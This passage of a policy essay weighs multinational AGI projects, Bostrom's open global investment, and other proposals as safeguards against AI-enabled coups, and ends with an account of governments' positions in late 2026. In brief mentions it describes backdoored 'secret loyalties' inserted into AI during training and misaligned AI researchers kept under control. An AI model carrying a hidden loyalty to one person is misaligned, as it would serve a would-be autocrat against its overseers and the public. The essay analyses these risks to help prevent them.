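MacAskill thinks a monopoly could be worth the danger of concentrated power because a project with no close competitor could slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Such a project could also ban particularly dangerous uses of AI and would have an easier time securing the model weights.

MacAskill (2026) is willing to reach AGI sooner in order to get this control. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum edition of his note, he explains that he expects far more work on safety once AI systems can do the research, so a month is worth more after that point than before it. He thinks people could control or pay such AI researchers even if the AIs' aims were imperfect, as long as the AIs were only about as capable as humans.

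Most of this concerns misaligned AI, but more time would also help prevent coups. Hadshar and Davidson agree that racing makes coups more likely, because safeguards take time and money to build. Auditors need weeks to examine training data, and engineers need years to build reliable locks for chips.

They doubt, however, that centralisation would gain much time. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American weights. And if a government created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. MacAskill's plan partly addresses this by inviting China to join, but nobody knows whether China would accept.

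MacAskill also replies that coalition members who fear one another will demand checks. This is a good reason to prefer a coalition to a single government, but it doesn't show that a coalition is safer than rival companies, which also have reasons to distrust one another.

Governments could also gain some of this time without a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a central body's approval for any training run that would produce much more capable AI. Companies would then have to wait, but no single organisation would hold everyone's weights. They also suggest a central project that would only carry out the first large stage of training and test the results for safety. It would then share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

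A multinational version of that slimmer project looks like the best compromise for preventing coups. Partner governments would oversee the shared training, and independent engineers at several companies could use strong AI to look for problems. A loyalty inserted into the AI during shared training would still reach every company, so the partners' inspectors would need to concentrate on that stage.

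### How likely is each alternative?

MacAskill's case is much stronger if, as he told Wiblin, the likely alternative to a multinational project is an American one.

Suppose the risk of a coup is 20% with a US-only project and 5% with regulated companies (these figures are also invented). If q is the chance that a US-only project would have been the outcome otherwise, then without a multinational project the expected risk is

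20% × q + 5% × (1 − q).

A multinational project with strong partners and an 8% risk would be an improvement if q, the probability that the United States centralises anyway, were above 20%. If its partners were weak and the risk were 15%, q would have to be above 67%. So the more likely people think US centralisation is, the more flaws they should accept in a multinational design.

Hadshar and Davidson don't think centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. American law also discourages monopolies, and a government that wants AI for its armed forces can buy it from contractors, as it does with aircraft.

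Campaigners could also change q. If they persuaded Washington that AGI belonged in one government project and the talks with allies then failed, the United States might centralise alone, which is the outcome the campaigners feared most. Hadshar and Davidson think it is better to improve both possible futures than to push for a central project.

### Could shareholders do the partners' job?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave AGI development to companies and let investors worldwide buy shares in them, a model he calls open global investment. It could involve one leading company or several, and he takes no position on which is better.

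In his example, AGI Corp is a publicly traded American company. Foreign governments buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and so do pension funds and private citizens around the world. The US government regulates the company and can stop it from deploying something unsafe, but promises not to nationalise it, force foreign shareholders to sell or impose punitive taxes. The company puts some of its data centres abroad to make these promises harder to break.

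Bostrom argues that this could make extreme concentrations of power less likely because the company and the government would both have real power. A president would need the company's help, and a chief executive would have to worry about the government. Wealthy and influential investors, including Americans, would lose money if the president seized the company, which would give them a personal reason to resist. They would also be defending ordinary property rights, which courts have enforced for centuries, rather than an untested treaty.

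Stock market rules could help expose a coup plot. Bostrom lists disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections among the reasons companies avoid going public, but both would help anyone watching for a coup. For example, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Selling shares widely doesn't necessarily spread control. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder share can have 1,000. If founder shares made up 1% of the total and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom chose these numbers only as an illustration, and he would ideally like votes to be widespread too.

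Bostrom also suggests an off-switch for American data centres that foreign countries could control together. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the machines would run as long as enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines. This switch would be harder for one country to misuse than MacAskill's switches, and it doesn't require a multinational project. Someone in the United States could still tamper with it.

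Private development offers the least protection against the company's own chief executive. In a Forethought note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a private developer would by default build AGI that is loyal either to the chief executive or to the company's ordinary governance. A chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, win it over, or ignore it and the shareholders. Company governance was not designed to control political power and has never had to.

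Some of Bostrom's protections could make this worse, because making it harder for a president to expropriate AGI Corp also makes it harder for a legitimate government to take the company from an executive who is planning a coup. Regulators could still order the company to stop, but they would need a way to enforce the order.

Bostrom's dual veto also fails if the president and the chief executive work together, and fast progress would bring them closer. Bostrom says regulation alone would be too slow if progress is fast, and that effective oversight might require regular meetings with senior officials or government representatives inside the company. These would speed up oversight but reduce the independence that the dual veto depends on. A foreign government with board seats and some of the off-switch keys could help, because it could refuse even if both Americans agreed.

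The biggest advantage of Bostrom's proposal is that it can start immediately. Governments could buy shares and strengthen whistleblower protection without a treaty, and Bostrom thinks the current system already resembles his model. But MacAskill and Hadshar expect the US government to take over a successful private project in a hurry and without foreign partners. If they are right, shareholders would lose influence after the takeover, when they would need it more.

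### A UN project, or several national ones

A UN-led project would give the strongest critics of the United States a say. China would have fewer reasons than Canada to excuse a power grab by an American president, and it wouldn't depend on American troops. But authoritarian governments would probably object to a model spec that forbade AI from helping a ruler stay in power illegally. So the project might protect American democracy quite well while giving dictators better tools to use at home.

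The Security Council's vetoes could hinder or help a plotter, depending on what the Council votes on. If the project needed the Council's permission to run each model, a single veto would stop a plotter from using a model, but it would also stop everyone else. An American veto would keep a model running if the Council had to vote to stop it.

Bostrom's main objections are practical. A project with staff from nearly 200 countries would be very hard to secure against spies. When he wrote in 2025, no international organisation ran a frontier AI project, and no national government was publicly known to run one.

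Several countries could develop frontier AI separately instead of sharing a project. An American president would then face foreign governments with comparable AI, which they could use to check American models or help his opponents. Because they wouldn't depend on a shared project, he couldn't cut off their access to AI by expelling them from it.

This would create more places where a coup could happen, and probably more racing. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of four leaders had autocratic aims was 59%. But a dictator in one of four equally advanced countries couldn't easily control the other three, so each coup would do less damage to the rest of the world.

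Middle powers, countries with influence but far less strength than the United States or China, would have difficulty keeping up with those two in AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match them on its own, but is more hopeful about what middle powers can do together. MacAskill mentions an "Airbus for AGI". France, Germany, Spain and the UK set up the aircraft maker Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly, and it now has most of the market.

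MacAskill treats a joint AGI project without the United States mainly as something other countries could threaten to start. Such a project would also be multinational, and they could set it up without a US president's consent. It wouldn't stop a president from misusing American AI, but he would no longer have a monopoly. The training ban in MacAskill's draft treaty would require partner countries to give up this option.

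### What about everyone outside the coalition?

A coalition could prevent any one leader from becoming a dictator and still dominate everyone else. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's design together have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to put any meaningful international control on AGI.

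MacAskill and Hadshar defend a democratic coalition partly by counting the people it represents. Moving from one ruler to a government of 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. They conclude that avoiding autocracy matters much more for the diversity of moral views than including every country does. This may be true, but it gives little reassurance to people in Nigeria, who would have no vote in either the autocracy or the coalition.

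To make exclusion more acceptable, the draft treaty offers non-members in good standing:

- a share of the profits
- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in products developed with AI
- a fair share of newly valuable resources
- a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty

The profit share would be small for most countries. If every country qualified, India, with around 18% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of the equity. Countries not in good standing would get none of these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade.

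Only members could buy frontier chips, which the treaty defines as Nvidia's H100 or better. Countries outside the coalition would therefore find it very hard to build AI that could check what the project was doing. They would have to trust a promise that the coalition could break with few consequences once it had superintelligence.

Forethought's note on world government warns that countries that fear permanent domination might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want outsiders to get major benefits and credible reassurances, but are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. An attack would also increase the risk of a coup by giving an American president a real emergency to use against his partners.

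Giving a few outside democracies keys to the project's chips would make the promise more credible than any wording could. Brazil and India, for example, could then help block an attack on their own sovereignty or a seizure of power in Washington. But the coalition would face more delay, and a hostile government would have more chances to interfere.

### Would the United States agree?

A multinational project requires the United States to accept limits on its own president, and a president who wants to seize power has the least reason to agree to them. The governments most willing to join may therefore be the ones that least need restraining.

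A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Keep MacAskill and Hadshar's assumption that 20% of leaders have autocratic aims. Suppose a president without such aims has a 50% chance of signing, and one with them has a 5% chance. The chance that a president who signs has autocratic aims is then

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2.4%.

The treaty would do little good while he was in office, because he was unlikely to attempt a coup anyway. Under his successor, the risk would return to 20%. Almost all of the benefit would come from binding later presidents, so a treaty that any of them could leave at short notice would be worth very little. Britain's experience after 1945 suggests that even friendly American governments may not feel bound for long.

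Davidson and colleagues offer the best reply to this problem, which is that leaders have reason to support limits while nobody knows who will control the most powerful AI. A president near the end of his last term might be especially willing to restrain his successor. This works only if he signs before AGI is so close that he expects to use it himself.

MacAskill lists several incentives that other countries could offer the United States. They could share the cost of training, which he expects to reach $1 trillion for the largest run by the end of the decade. At that price, the eight smaller founders' 15% stake would be worth roughly $150 billion. Other countries could also supply skilled researchers, guarantee the United States first access to the best chips, and perhaps refuse to sell those chips to anyone outside the project.

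Another incentive is that some American researchers might refuse to work for a purely national project. MacAskill adds that partners could help most with recruitment if AI researchers disliked the president. Such refusals could be a useful check on a would-be autocrat, but only while the project still needs human researchers.

If incentives weren't enough, partners could make threats. Besides withholding chip-making equipment, they could threaten to ban American AI from their markets or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Some countries could threaten cyberattacks or even war. MacAskill concedes that many of these steps are far from likely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to gain control over them. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible if the United States keeps control of most decisions. Such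 an agreement would be easier to reach, but it would protect the partners less.

According to MacAskill, American leaders will care most about sharing the cost if they think AI will be about as important as electricity. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will pay much more, and other countries will make more serious threats. MacAskill thinks a multinational project is more likely in the second situation, though he considers the first more likely overall. But leaders who expect an intelligence explosion also have the strongest reason to keep AGI for themselves, so they could just as easily choose a US-only project.

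### Where governments stood in late 2026

By the start of December 2026, no government appeared to have formally proposed a joint AGI project. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. That same month, Amodei called for global cooperation on the pace of development and promised outside evaluators at Anthropic. The United States and China had also agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. None of these measures would give a foreign government a veto over an American model.

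The United States does cooperate with allies on science. In October, it and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, which aims to use advanced AI for scientific discovery and give researchers more access to computing power, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, four of the eight partners in MacAskill's design, are among the countries involved and may get useful access to American machines without gaining authority over them.

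Other governments want binding limits. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how the leaders of Norway, Finland, Canada and France began to organise in September. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published a two-page paper calling for AI to stay under human control and suggesting a global supervisory regime. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms. The leaders and their aides saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks.

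Twenty countries and the European Union then issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Australia and Canada signed, as did non-democracies such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but Britain did not. Chatham House also describes a speech in which Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for like-minded countries to form coalitions to build AI as well as govern it. That is the closest any of these governments has come to an allied project, though building AI together could mean much less than building AGI.

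These countries have some bargaining power even without a shared project. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that these countries should let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before deployment and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their commentary, reports that more than 30 political leaders had backed creating an international AI agency. Audits required for market access could help expose a secret loyalty in a commercial model, but they wouldn't cover a model that a president kept for himself.

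Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for work on what middle powers could do, such as using their place in the chip supply chain or acting as neutral inspectors for agreements between the great powers.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Charter" on AI. According to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the charter would ensure that people can intervene when AI systems go wrong, require developers to report risks and incidents, give independent experts access to models, and steer AI towards beneficial uses. Britain also plans to let other countries use the expertise of its AI Security Institute, so that they can evaluate advanced models without relying on the developers. The charter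 is only a British proposal so far, and it would leave the models and computers with the companies and countries that already have them.
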